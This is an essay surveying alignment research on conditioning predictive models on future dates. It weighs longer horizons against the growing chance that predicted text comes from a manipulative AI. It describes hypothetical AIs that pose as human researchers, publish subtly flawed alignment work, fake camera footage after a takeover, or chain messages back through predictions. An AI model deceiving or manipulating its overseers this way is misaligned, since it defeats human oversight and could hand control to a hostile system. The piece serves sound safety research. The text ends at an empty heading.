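# How far into the future to condition a predictive model when later worlds are more likely to be run by AI

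## What does it mean to ask a predictor for text from the future?

A predictor is an AI model trained only to predict observations, most often text. Large language models start out close to this, since developers first train them to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. Texts carry dates, so a user could give a predictor the heading of a document from some later year and have it produce a likely continuation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have proposed asking a predictor for alignment research from a future year and using it now. Choosing the year is difficult because a later one allows more time for better research but also more time for someone to build a dangerous AI, which may then write the text.

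A recurring example in this literature is the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work. Suppose someone asks a predictor for the forum's posts from January 2030. The horizon of the request is the time between the present and that date. In December 2026, the horizon is a little over three years. It was about seven years when *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) used a forum post from 2030 as an illustration.

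### The world and the camera

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as a model of the world combined with a model of the instrument that records it. They took this idea from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, in which an AI forecasts the footage from a camera in a vault that holds a diamond. To forecast well, the AI needs some model of the vault, thieves and anything else that might affect the diamond. It also needs a model of the camera, because the camera records only part of what happens in the vault and a thief can put a screen in front of it.

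A language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing ends up on the internet, and a developer's software collects it, filters it and cuts it into the small units the model processes. The user can't get anything from the model that never makes it through this procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a strong predictive model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and more distant matters coarsely. They find it implausible that such a model would need to represent only the writer, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. For example, a forum post from 2030 would build on other people's results and answer objections somebody had raised the month before.

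A vault camera delivers its frames in order, but a training corpus mixes texts from many years, so the model has to infer a text's date along with other hidden facts. Because the date is a variable, we can ask for text from 2030, but it is doubtful that this will work, since no training example had that date.

### Conditioning on observations

Conditioning means giving the predictor some observations as if they had occurred and asking what would be observed with them. Prompting is the everyday form of it: the user's text stands for something that turned up in the training data, and the model continues it. In an ideal predictor this amounts to an inference back from the observation to the worlds that could have produced it, and then forward again to new text:

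P(text | observation) = Σ P(text | world, observation) × P(world | observation)

The sum runs over all the worlds the predictor can represent. By Bayes' rule, P(world | observation) is proportional to P(observation | world) × P(world), so a world gets a lot of weight if it was likely before the observation and makes the observation likely.

A predictor can infer backward in time as easily as forward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the predictor already has, so the same sentence can produce text from different worlds. Their other example is the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that also had the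 information that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake.

The formula has no term for quality. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a request for a great many paperclips, which yields a person who goes to a shop and buys a lot of them, because that is the most likely way for the request to come true. Hubinger and colleagues had the same problem when they gave GPT-3.5, a language model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a paper with that title would contain. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organization in the field, the continuation at least claimed to offer a full solution, but they had no way to tell whether it was the best the model could do.

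A user can condition a predictor on observations but has no direct way to condition it on facts. Observations can mislead, as when the camera shows a diamond while the vault is empty. In the running example, the user can't feed in the fact that it is 2030, only a page that bears that date. If developers marked every training text with its web address and date, the user could supply the forum's address and a date in 2030, which is better evidence than a line in a title. But the mark is also an observation, and somebody may have faked it or got it wrong. Nor can the user condition directly on alignment having been solved. The nearest substitute is something like a set of signed statements from respected researchers that a certain textbook contains a valid solution.

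*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that can answer questions about facts. Its training sources would be turned into statements, most of them of the form "this person claimed x on this date". The plain factual form would be reserved for such things as direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. A user could then ask how likely an alignment method is to work, rather than how likely a forum post is to recommend it. The paper sets out what this conversion must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. With an ordinary text predictor, users can still get at facts only through observations that imply them.

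### Fixing a date or fixing an outcome

Conditioning on a date specifies only when and where the text appears. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the simplest case, which is to ask for a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will be five years from now. This request doesn't specify what researchers will have found by then, and they may have found very little.

An outcome condition also specifies what somebody achieved. Jermyn's example is the observation that next year someone produces what looks like a perfect solution to alignment. Jermyn's earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), gives a far more elaborate example, in which humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spends 2% of its economic output on alignment and maintains both policies for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers produce a textbook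 with proofs, and over the following century people and proof-checking machines confirm it. The predictor has to supply the textbook's contents.

The two kinds of condition affect the weights in the formula very differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government pays for a huge alignment program before 2030 in 5% of the worlds a predictor considers. A verified solution by 2030 has a 10% chance in those worlds and a 1% chance in all the others. The forum has posts in January 2030 either way, so asking for them leaves the share of worlds with the program at 5%. Asking for a verified solution raises it to about 34%. An outcome condition gives more weight to worlds with anything that makes the outcome more likely, including things the user never mentioned and might not want.

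Jermyn warned that a distant date leaves time for a deceptive AI to appear, and that an improbable achievement makes such an AI a more likely explanation of what was observed.

A request can specify both a date and an event. Lucassen (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, imagined a prompt that opens with invented press statements and news articles about a worldwide agreement to work on alignment, and ends with the title "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". The title alone would do little more than set a date. The invented articles add an event, so the predictor has to predict text from worlds where the agreement happened.

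### What the extra years provide

To continue a post from 2030, the predictor has to fill in the intervening years. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a researcher who starts a project. If the predictor is conditioned on the start of the project and asked for an observation from a year later, its prediction has to account for what the researcher did during that year. If the work ends in a correct and surprising proof, a predictor that gets the final text right has in some sense found the proof too.

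Predicting text from the future need not involve a day-by-day simulation. One commenter on Jermyn's first post objected that talk of simulating whole worlds belongs in science fiction, and noted that AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, predicts the shape of a protein without simulating how it folds. The objection is fair against the more literal versions of the idea, but weaker against the modest version, in which the predictor takes whatever shortcuts it can and the user cares only about the final text. But a predictor that cannot work out the research will still produce text that resembles a research post, and a longer horizon gives it more research to work out.

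The extra years matter less if alignment can be split into many separate subproblems. The user can then request the forum's posts for the same near date many times, steer each run toward a different subproblem, and combine the results. Jermyn worried that alignment might instead require serial research, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel runs cannot replace that kind of work, and the obvious way to get more of it is to condition on a later date. Whatever the date, the user receives only what can be written as text. Lucassen observed that a predicted world may contain an important policy victory or a generation of skilled researchers, but the user gets neither.

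### Two assumptions

The discussion of horizons assumes that the model only predicts, which training on text does not guarantee. Hubinger and colleagues list other things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy and a deceptive, power-seeking agent. They need a model that predicts each output as well as it can, and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. If the researchers of 2030 also use the predictor, its output would depend on its own output. Jermyn wanted to exclude this because it invites self-fulfilling predictions. Lucassen assumed that the model predicts as if nobody reads the output of its copies in the predicted world.

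This assumption probably fits finished commercial models poorly, because developers train them further with rewards. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding a model's outputs for their effect on human evaluators pushes it toward steering people. In their design, the effects of releasing a prediction never feed back into training.

The other assumption is that the model forecasts later text. Given the heading "January 2030", it might instead produce what a person today would write under that date. A model whose training data stop years earlier could treat a page dated 2030 as more likely to be fiction or mislabeled than to be from 2030. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of early 2023 mostly worked this way. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it otherwise. They initially included an example in which a future date seemed to improve the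 model's answer, but removed it after further checks left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year a model treats as current, both by asking it and by giving it openings such as "In 2019 there" to find the year at which the most likely next verb changes from the past tense to the present or future. Telling the model that it was some other year changed its stated year to the right one in 94.6% of cases, over 351 target years, but moved the change of tense to the right year in only 1.7%. Further training on texts with shifted years moved the change of tense to the target year in just one model out of eight.

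This result concerns verb tense, which is very different from a forecast of research. The 13 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues compared are also small by current standards, and their training data ends in 2023 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason for caution about putting a date in a prompt, because the date may change the year a model states while leaving much of its other behavior unchanged.

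If this second assumption fails, a request for text from 2030 gets the same kind of text as a request for 2040. Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could probably train models to forecast even if models do not do so by default. Developers could present the training texts in chronological order, so that the model always has to predict something later than anything it has already been trained on. Or they could attach true dates and addresses to all the training texts and put a later date in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that, with the first method, most of the steps into the future during training would be very short, and skill at predicting the next minute may not carry over directly to the next five years.

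### Where the question came from

The idea of asking an AI for research that people have not yet written predates work on language models as predictors. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions, and the risk that an oracle would manipulate people through its answers. One remedy is the counterfactual oracle, whose operators score an answer only when nobody gets to read it, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader.

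In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to such an oracle. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum during some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. This effectively conditions on a date. Armstrong awarded Wei Dai the prize for counterfactual oracles in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020). In the original thread, someone had immediately asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. Another participant suggested using only short-range oracles as a precaution.

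The discussion resumed in the summer of 2022, now about language models. In the first post, written in response to a prompt from Hubinger, Jermyn let the user rewrite the past freely. The user could suppose that AI had been banned in the year 2000 and ask for the textbook from the year 4000. In the follow-up of July 21, Jermyn allowed conditions only on observations later than the training data, because an imperfect model might handle futures that continue from that data and still fail on invented histories. Without the ban, the user had to choose how far ahead to look, and Jermyn suggested five years, or less for anyone who thinks a deceptive AI could arrive within five. In a post of September 1, Lucassen weighed the risk of a manipulated prediction against the risk of running out of time in the real world.

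Hubinger, Jermyn and their colleagues brought this work together in a paper in early 2023. They wrote that asking a predictor for text from the Alignment Forum of 2050 could be very powerful, but warned that the future may contain malign AIs whose writing nobody should read. They remained agnostic about whether to ask about the future at all or about an altered version of the present.

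## Why does a later date make the predicted text more dangerous?

A forum post from 2040 is more likely than one from 2028 to be written by an AI, and that AI is likely to be more capable. The worry is that the AI might be manipulative, meaning that it is misaligned and shapes the text to influence whoever reads the prediction. AI authorship and greater capability don't make the post dangerous by themselves.

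### Three probabilities

For a manipulative AI to be the author, an AI has to have written the text, it has to be powerful enough to deceive expert readers, and it has to be misaligned and write to influence the people who read the prediction. The chance of all this is a product:

P(manipulative AI author) = P(AI author) × P(powerful | AI author) × P(manipulative | powerful AI author)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AIs write 50% of the forum's posts in 2030, that 20% of those come from powerful AIs, and that 10% of the powerful ones are manipulative. A randomly chosen post then has a 1% chance of coming from a manipulative AI. If the figures for 2040 are 90%, 90% and 20%, the chance is about 16%. The share of AI-written posts is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because it less than doubles while the chance of getting a post from a manipulative AI rises about sixteenfold.

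AIs will probably write more of the text and gain more power over time, but they may not become more misaligned. If researchers solve alignment in 2035, a powerful AI built in 2040 may well be safer than one built in 2033. But an AI that took control in 2033 and kept it would still decide what appears on the forum in 2040. A user who asks for text from 2040 therefore takes on the risk from every earlier year, even if alignment has improved since.

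*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* gives a rough estimate that the world 50 years from now has a "decent chance" of containing a deceptive AI, while the chance for five years from now is small. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen similarly writes that a thousand years of predicted history would probably include a misaligned AI at some point, but that requesting ten years might be fine.

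### How a strong result points to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect predictors to attribute more text to AIs as time goes on. The first is that there will be more AI-written text, so any given article is more likely to be an example of it. The second is that the date changes who most likely produced work of a given quality. In their chess example, given only that a game was exceptionally strong, the players were most likely exceptional humans if it took place in 1990, but a computer almost certainly played it if it took place in 2022 and the play was strong enough.

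The same inference applies to research. Suppose AIs write 20% of the forum's posts in some future year, and one in a hundred of their posts contains a major result, compared with one in a thousand of people's posts. AIs would then write about 71% of the posts with major results. At an earlier date, when AIs write 5% of the posts and do no better than people, they would write only 5% of the posts with major results.

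This matters even if the user conditions only on a date. Someone who asks for all the posts from a month in 2030 will want to read the most impressive ones, which are the ones an AI is most likely to have written. If the request itself specifies an achievement, the predictor raises the probability of an AI author before it writes anything, and raises it further if the achievement is improbable.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI". It produced a bland article about jobs and the misuse of technology, then added that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author right after the heading, before any article, the model answered "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have treated its own text as evidence that an AI was writing. This is an anecdote about one model, and its developers had also trained it further with human feedback, which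 might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

An AI author can be harmless, and the danger depends on it having a reason to mislead. A chess program does not try to influence the people who replay its games, and a well-aligned research AI might write exactly the posts the user hoped for.

### Why an AI would write for readers in its past

If people in 2026 ask a predictor for a forum's posts from 2040, the prediction depends on what an AI would post in 2040. If that AI would post something manipulative, an accurate predictor will show the text to people in 2026. Hubinger and colleagues say the AI would only need to publish alignment work that manipulates the people who see it in a prediction. In Jermyn's example, the AI poses as a human researcher and publishes very good work with a subtle flaw, and anyone who builds an AI according to that work hands control to the AI that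 published the work.

A more accurate model would not avoid this danger. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, notes in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that if a model expects somebody to hack a camera, it is correct to predict the false picture. By the same logic, a perfect predictor would reproduce a manipulative post word for word.

The AI would still need a motive, since the text seems to gain it nothing in its own world. Lucassen mentions three possible motives. The simplest is that the AI may suspect it is part of a prediction. If it is right, the text is its only chance to affect the world outside, and it loses little by trying if it is wrong.

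Another motive comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but people who would pay do better on average. An AI that reasons this way might accept a small loss in its own world because the same policy gives it influence in worlds where it doesn't exist but people predict what it would have written.

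Lucassen's remaining suggestion is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere, and so has a reason to act in ways that benefit them all. A misaligned AI might then write texts that help similar AIs gain power in other worlds, expecting them to do the same for it.

A dangerous text could also come about in a more ordinary way, without any of this reasoning. A misaligned AI in 2040 might want to mislead the alignment researchers of 2040, perhaps to keep them from noticing that it is misaligned. It would publish flawed research, and the predictor would deliver the same research to readers in 2026. This AI has no interest in the readers of predictions, so it isn't a manipulative AI in the strict sense, but its text could do much of the same harm.

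### Would such an AI bother?

Lucassen assumes, rather than argues, that an AI would act on these motives. He assumes that it knows people run such predictions, wants to extend its influence to their world, and can anticipate what they will ask for and which parts of the output they will read. He also assumes that anyone who reads a prediction from a world with such an AI loses immediately. These assumptions are useful for planning against the worst case, but they imply that every misaligned AI in the predicted world is manipulative, and some may have no interest in the past.

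*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* compares a predicted AI with humans, who often discuss the possibility that they live in a simulation but hardly let it affect what they do. An AI might be just as indifferent, but it might also have better evidence than we have that it is simulated, especially if the user's conditions produced a very strange world. The post concludes that an AI acting on this possibility is plausible enough that nobody should rule it out. It adds that such an AI might behave normally until the moment that matters, such as a request for an alignment solution.

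The comparison with people is weak for another reason. Someone who wonders today whether the world is a simulation has no idea who would be running it or what they would want to read. An AI in 2040 might have records of who used predictors in 2026, which forum they asked about and what they did with the answers, so it could write for those users.

The effort needed to fake alignment research is probably not much of an obstacle for an AI. Lucassen imagines one that has secretly taken over the world and makes people produce fake alignment research for a thousand years, because that is very little time to an AI with whole galaxies at its disposal. With an ordinary date condition, the deception could take as little effort as writing one post.

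An AI might also manipulate the predictor's beliefs about its own situation. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes agents who run short simulations of a predictor so that the real predictor concludes it is probably in a simulation and predicts whatever the simulators choose. With few resources, they could then influence important decisions in any civilization that relies on such predictors. Choosing an earlier date would not remove this danger. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, and note that it could arise whatever the user conditions on if the predictor thought from the start that its training data probably came from a simulation.

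Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires only that some misaligned AIs care about fooling people in the past, since a predictor that takes these AIs into account will sometimes predict their text. That is enough to show that the risk exists, but its size depends on what fraction of misaligned AIs would care, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. If one in ten would, the risk from this source is a tenth of what Lucassen's assumptions imply.

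### Can a model imitate a writer far abler than itself?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor can be dangerous before it is superintelligent, even though it could not work out everything a superintelligent AI would write. They say it only needs to understand that malign superintelligences could exist and might try to do dangerous things, which people already understand. It doesn't need any examples in its training data. They even expect predictors to produce text from imagined malign superintelligences before any real ones exist.

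Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human alignment researcher who does their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. This person is no cleverer than other researchers, but trusting their advice would be very unwise. Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could put humanity's survival at risk. The predictor's best guess at a manipulative text is supposed to be dangerous in the same way.

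The analogy shows that an imitator can be untrustworthy without being superintelligent, but an imitator can carry out only the deceptions it is able to produce. If a manipulative post from 2040 depends on a flaw that no present researcher would notice, a weak predictor can't find that flaw either and would have to substitute something else. Since a skilled manipulator would make the post look like honest research, the weak predictor's version may be an ordinary post with ordinary mistakes.

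A predictor that can't work out the deceptions of 2040 probably can't work out the discoveries the user wants from 2040 either, so the benefit and the danger tend to grow together, though not necessarily at the same rate. Writing a plausible proposal with a hidden flaw is usually easier than writing a correct one, so a predictor may be able to mislead experts before it can solve their problems. Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because such a request makes an AI author more likely without improving the output. By the same reasoning, if a model can't predict research beyond the level of 2030, asking it for research from 2040 adds only risk.

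Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training on prediction alone has so far produced predictors rather than agents with goals of their own, even as models have grown much larger. He lowered his estimate of the chance that this training produces a dangerous agent from 5–10% to 1–5%. The main problem of this general kind that developers had met in practice was misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a character with bad aims. This is evidence for part of the mechanism, since it shows that models can imitate misaligned characters, but it doesn't show that they can imitate deceptions beyond their own abilities.

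In the comments on his 2024 post, Hudson agreed that current systems don't show the problem of predicting manipulated observations, and said he was concerned about more powerful ones. One commenter still considered it a "huge and important problem" that a predictor might predict the output of a deceptive AI. Another doubted the whole plan, partly because waiting for models good enough to predict future research means using larger models, which are riskier in themselves.

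In their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading a model's prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal. This is surely too pessimistic for a weak predictor, but the assumption becomes more reasonable as predictors improve, which is also when their predictions of future research become useful.

### Manipulation through human authors

If the danger comes from AI authors, developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, while keeping human writing about AIs. The model might then learn that its data is collected only from human writers, and go on predicting human text even for a future full of AIs.

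Hubinger and colleagues see difficulties with filtering AI text out of the training data so that a model learns that such text never appears. The filter has to be almost perfect, because if any AI text gets through, that rule no longer fits the data. Even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to make sure that a model learns this rule and not another that fits the same data.

Developers may also find it hard to tell which text to remove. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a related problem with distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on another model's outputs. If the original model is misaligned, removing its visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns. This problem concerns the trained model's character rather than the worlds it predicts, but it suggests that developers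 would have to remove text based on its source rather than on whether it looks harmful.

All of this would still leave the difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues call perhaps the most fatal, which is that a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wants. It might persuade a respected researcher of a false theorem, or fund a research program that leads nowhere. The researcher would then post the result in good faith, and a model that predicts only human text would predict that post.

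For this reason, the product of three probabilities can understate the danger, because it covers only posts that an AI wrote itself. The usual measure in this literature is simulation risk, the chance that the predicted text comes from a world with a manipulative AI in it, whoever wrote the text. This measure can overstate the danger. A new manipulative AI with little influence would leave most human posts unchanged, so the text would be harmless, but the AI's presence would still add to the simulation risk. The measure becomes more accurate at later dates, when such an AI has had more time to affect what people write.

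### Is the method safe only if the future was already safe?

Hubinger and colleagues raise an objection to the method as a whole. Asking for text from a future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist then, but very unsafe if they are likely to. The method therefore seems to work only where things were going to go well anyway, and to do nothing to reduce the overall risk from AI.

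Suppose there is a 30% chance that a misaligned AI takes over by 2050, and the predictor's estimate is also 30%. A user asks for the forum's posts from 2050. Assume for simplicity that text from a world without a takeover solves alignment and text from a world with one leads to disaster. The user then has a 70% chance of success, but someone who never used the predictor would have the same chance of reaching 2050 without a takeover. Because the predicted future can differ from the real one, the method would rescue some people who were heading for disaster and ruin others who were not, without changing the overall chance of success.

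The two figures are equal because the prediction covers the same years as the danger. A request for text from 2030 carries only the risk that falls before 2030, while the research it provides could lower the risk in all the years afterward. If the risk before 2030 is 3% and is independent of the real 30% risk, the user breaks even when the research lowers the real risk to just under 28%. If the research lowers it to 20%, the chance of success rises from 70% to about 78%.

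Lucassen generalizes this reply. When a plan has to survive several independent dangers, he argues, it makes sense to increase a small risk to reduce a large one. In 2022 he considered simulation risk very small because nobody was running such predictions yet. He suggested accepting more of it to reduce timeout risk, the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the safety research is done. His reason explains why the total risk from such predictions was small at the time, but not how dangerous any single request would be.

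Hubinger and colleagues say their objection holds unless someone finds a way around the problem, and they look for conditions that make powerful AIs less likely in the predicted world. A short horizon is the simplest of these, but it works only if a few years of research are enough to make a difference. If alignment takes decades of serial research, a request for 2030 provides too little of it, and a user who moves the date to 2050 faces the 70% risk again.

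## What is the case for asking only about the near future?

Several researchers have recommended a short horizon to protect against a manipulative AI, but their proposals range from a few days to five years.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out the general argument in 2022. He began with the idea of having an AI imitate alignment researchers and letting the imitations solve alignment. He thought this was the best of the naive proposals, since a good imitation should do at least as well as the real researchers and might work faster. But most people who suggest it have a text predictor in mind, and Wentworth thought that predicting what a researcher will post in 2050 is very different from running a copy of that researcher for decades in a quiet, stable place where no AI ever takes over.

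### Too little foresight or too much

Wentworth gave the example of asking a predictor for a post he might write in 2050. The post is worth reading only if it contains ideas nobody has had yet, so the predictor has to generalize far beyond the writing in its training data. But a predictor that generalizes too well may correctly predict that AI will take over before 2050. It will then return what a vastly superhuman AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth. The user needs a predictor that generalizes well enough to produce new ideas, but not so well that it predicts the takeover. Wentworth said that nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

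He thought a post dated 2025 was safer to ask for than one dated 2050. The nearer date requires the model to generalize less and leaves less time for an AI takeover. The equivalent dates today would be about 2029 and 2054.

The gap may be narrower for distant dates than he describes, because a predictor could probably start writing as a hostile AI long before it could write a useful post from 2050.

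One reader asked why the user couldn't request a post by someone who has worked in a safe, stable environment for 30 years. Wentworth replied that all the training data comes from our world. Because the data includes posts from many years, a model could plausibly learn how the forum changes over time and extend the trend. But the only information it has about a world where AI never takes over is guesses written by people in ours. If he is right, the date is one of the few things about the predicted world that a user can change and expect the prediction to reflect.

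### Wentworth's measure in bits

Wentworth measured how much help humanity needs in bits. Each halving of humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI adds one bit, so if the chance is p, humanity needs −log₂ p bits. If a predictor puts the chance at 1 in 32, humanity needs 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. If humanity needs 20 bits, its chance is about 1 in a million.

He argued that imitating people can safely supply only a few bits, so the method works best when humanity is already close to surviving. Suppose a predictor gives a 1 in 32 chance that no AI takes over by 2050. About 31 of every 32 texts it produces for that year will come from worlds under an AI's control. If it gives a 3% chance of a takeover before 2028, about 97 of every 100 texts it produces for 2028 will come from worlds without one, which is only about 0.04 bits short of certainty.

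Wentworth also considered editing a predictor's internals so that it assumes no takeover occurs. At 20 bits this would help very little, because the most likely explanations for humanity's survival would then be other one-in-a-million events, such as an asteroid strike, a nuclear war or the arrival of aliens. Hardly any of those worlds would have alignment researchers working as normal.

He also used bits to measure how far a predictor must generalize from its training data. A reader objected that improbable conditions can be easy to handle. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any particular 20-day sequence of weather has a probability of about 1 in a million, but the world it describes is ordinary. This is a good objection to using bits to measure difficulty. It doesn't affect the argument about dates, which depends on who will be writing the forum's posts in 2050 and doesn't assume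 that posts from that year are improbable.

Another reader doubted that anyone could justify odds as bad as 1 in a million. Wentworth answered that the predictor's certainty matters more than ours. Someone today might put the chance of a takeover by 2050 at 50% because they don't know. A predictor that can foresee the research of 2050 might assign 1% or 99%. Nearly all its texts from that year would then be safe, or nearly all would be dangerous, and the user couldn't tell which. A user who asks about next month faces much less of this uncertainty.

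### Five years, or one step at a time

Jermyn proposed asking about a future five years away, or fewer if that seems too risky. Five years would give researchers a five-year lead. Jermyn thought the user could make the chance of importing a misaligned AI's research very small by adjusting the number of years. The five-year figure was an illustration from a time when most forecasts put dangerous AI further away than they do now.

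A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* gave another reason to stay close to the present. Everyone in this discussion assumes that the real world contains no manipulative AI yet, so the futures that most naturally follow from it also start without one. If a future is very unlikely given the present, more of its probability comes from other pasts, including some in which an AI secretly took over a couple of years ago. The commenter therefore wanted to simulate only worlds that are "decently probable given today's state". The forum a year from now easily qualifies, but Jermyn's two thousand years of research under a ban on AI does not.

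Wentworth imagined that models reach human-level intelligence next month, that nobody can delay their release, and that you are the one prompting them. In that situation, he advised asking for alignment research from a short way into the future, and reading it before asking for anything later. The first texts might contain warnings, or a better plan than asking for more research. He still thought this was unlikely to work, but knew of no better immediate plan.

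Going in stages has a risk of its own, since each text is another chance to meet a manipulative AI. Suppose the chance is 1% for a text from one year ahead, 2% for two years, and so on up to 5% for five years, and that the risks are independent. Someone who reads all five texts runs a total risk of about 14%, compared with 5% for going straight to the fifth year. Someone who finds what they need in the first two texts and stops runs a risk of about 3%. Going in stages is therefore good advice if the early texts are likely to be enough, or to give a reason to stop.

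### A few days to a week

Hubinger and colleagues think that if strong predictors exist when dangerous AI is imminent, it would be unsafe to ask about the long-term consequences of an action. They think predictions covering a few days to a week might still be safe, although quite risky.

Such short predictions are meant to help users choose between actions. A user could suppose that an open letter appears tomorrow, ask the model to predict the news a week later, and repeat this with hundreds of other letters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using this method to find the arguments and actions most likely to persuade AI developers to slow down, postpone a release, turn to safety work or combine in one organization. They warn that a predictor could also help people argue convincingly for false claims, so users should make sure a claim is true before looking for the best way to promote it.

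In the earlier discussion of oracles, a similar suggestion was to let them predict only a few minutes ahead. A hostile AI would then have to take over the world and tamper with the result within those minutes. The shorter the horizon, the more output people could safely read.

Someone in that discussion also showed how a narrow question limits the damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI arises within the next month. A user who asks for a full text from the end of the month has a 1% chance of getting that AI's message. If the user instead asks whether a research direction has more than a 20% chance of succeeding by then, the AI can shift the overall chance of success by only about one percentage point, because it exists in only 1% of the possible futures. A yes therefore still means that the chance of success in a world without the AI is above 19%. The user can rely on this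 answer, although it gives much less information than a full text.

Hubinger and colleagues make an exception for predictions of ruin. Nobody should trust a prediction that the world will look wonderful after a powerful AI is released, because the AI might have faked the camera footage. But they think a prediction of ruin is probably trustworthy, and it might persuade the developers not to release the AI. This check would catch only AIs that can't make the world look fine after taking over.

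### Earlier models can look further

The safe horizon also depends on when people use the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues note that weaker models arrive earlier, when malign superintelligence is further away, so people can use them to predict consequences further ahead. They suggest using these models to compare AI policies and find ways to delay dangerous AI.

The limit on the horizon is therefore more like a fixed date than a fixed length of time. If the risk becomes serious in 2035, a user in 2027 can look about eight years ahead, but a user in 2034 can look only one. The 2027 model, however, will probably be worse at predicting eight years of research than the 2034 model would be. Hubinger and colleagues also expect powerful predictors to bring dangerous AI closer, because other people will use them to build more capable systems. They conclude that very little time will remain once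 a predictor can produce a full solution to AI safety.

### Other people's horizons

A user who asks only about the near future can still receive a message from the distant future if people in the predicted world also use predictors. Suppose everyone looks one month ahead. Next month's researchers will have read predictions of work from the following month, and the researchers doing that work will have read predictions from the month after that. Sixty such steps reach five years ahead, so an AI that takes over in 2031 could pass a message back to the present even though nobody looked more than a month ahead.

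Participants in the oracle discussion called this a bucket chain. One remedy was never to use an oracle during a period that another oracle is predicting. Another was to agree on a date that no prediction may cover. This would break the chain at that date, but a hostile AI that arose earlier would still be a danger. Both remedies require worldwide cooperation, and people would be tempted to look a little further ahead than the rules allow. The problem disappears if the predictor assumes that nobody reads its copies' output, as Lucassen supposed, but the case for short horizons then depends on that assumption.

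People might not respect the limit either. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a member of a careful team who asks the model about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, or about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, and reads something manipulative. Typing in a later date is much easier than training a new model, so one careful organization can't protect everyone else.

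### What a short horizon gives up

The main drawback of asking only about the near future is that researchers gain less serial research time. Hubinger and colleagues warn that limiting the time span could leave the method much less useful than other ways of using AI. Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and that alignment needs 13 years of serial research. If researchers can absorb a text from five years ahead at once, they gain five years and finish with two to spare. A text from one week ahead gains them only a week, so they don't finish in time. If alignment needs 20 years, even the text from five years ahead leaves them five years short.

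Jermyn rejected the obvious remedy of taking five years of research, conditioning on it existing today, and asking for another five, because the sudden appearance of so much research would be evidence of a powerful AI.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a tradeoff in which a user accepts more simulation risk to get more uninterrupted serial time. Lucassen advises dividing long tasks so that each request gets as much work done as possible before the chance of an AI arising in the predicted world begins to climb. On this view, a horizon can be too short. If the risk stays close to zero for three years, a user who stops after six months gives up two and a half years of research for almost no extra safety.

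How much the loss matters depends on what the research has to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues expect their method to work only up to a certain level of capability, roughly what the most capable group of people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope this will cover everything the first models able to transform the world can do, and that people can use those models to align the next ones. If so, a few years of predicted research might be enough. But real researchers don't work under perfect conditions, so a plain copy of the forum from five years ahead would fall well below this limit.

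A near date also rules out anything that people could not plausibly do by then. For example, next week's forum posts will be much like last week's, so even a predictor far more capable than any researcher will predict ordinary posts.

### The present or the future?

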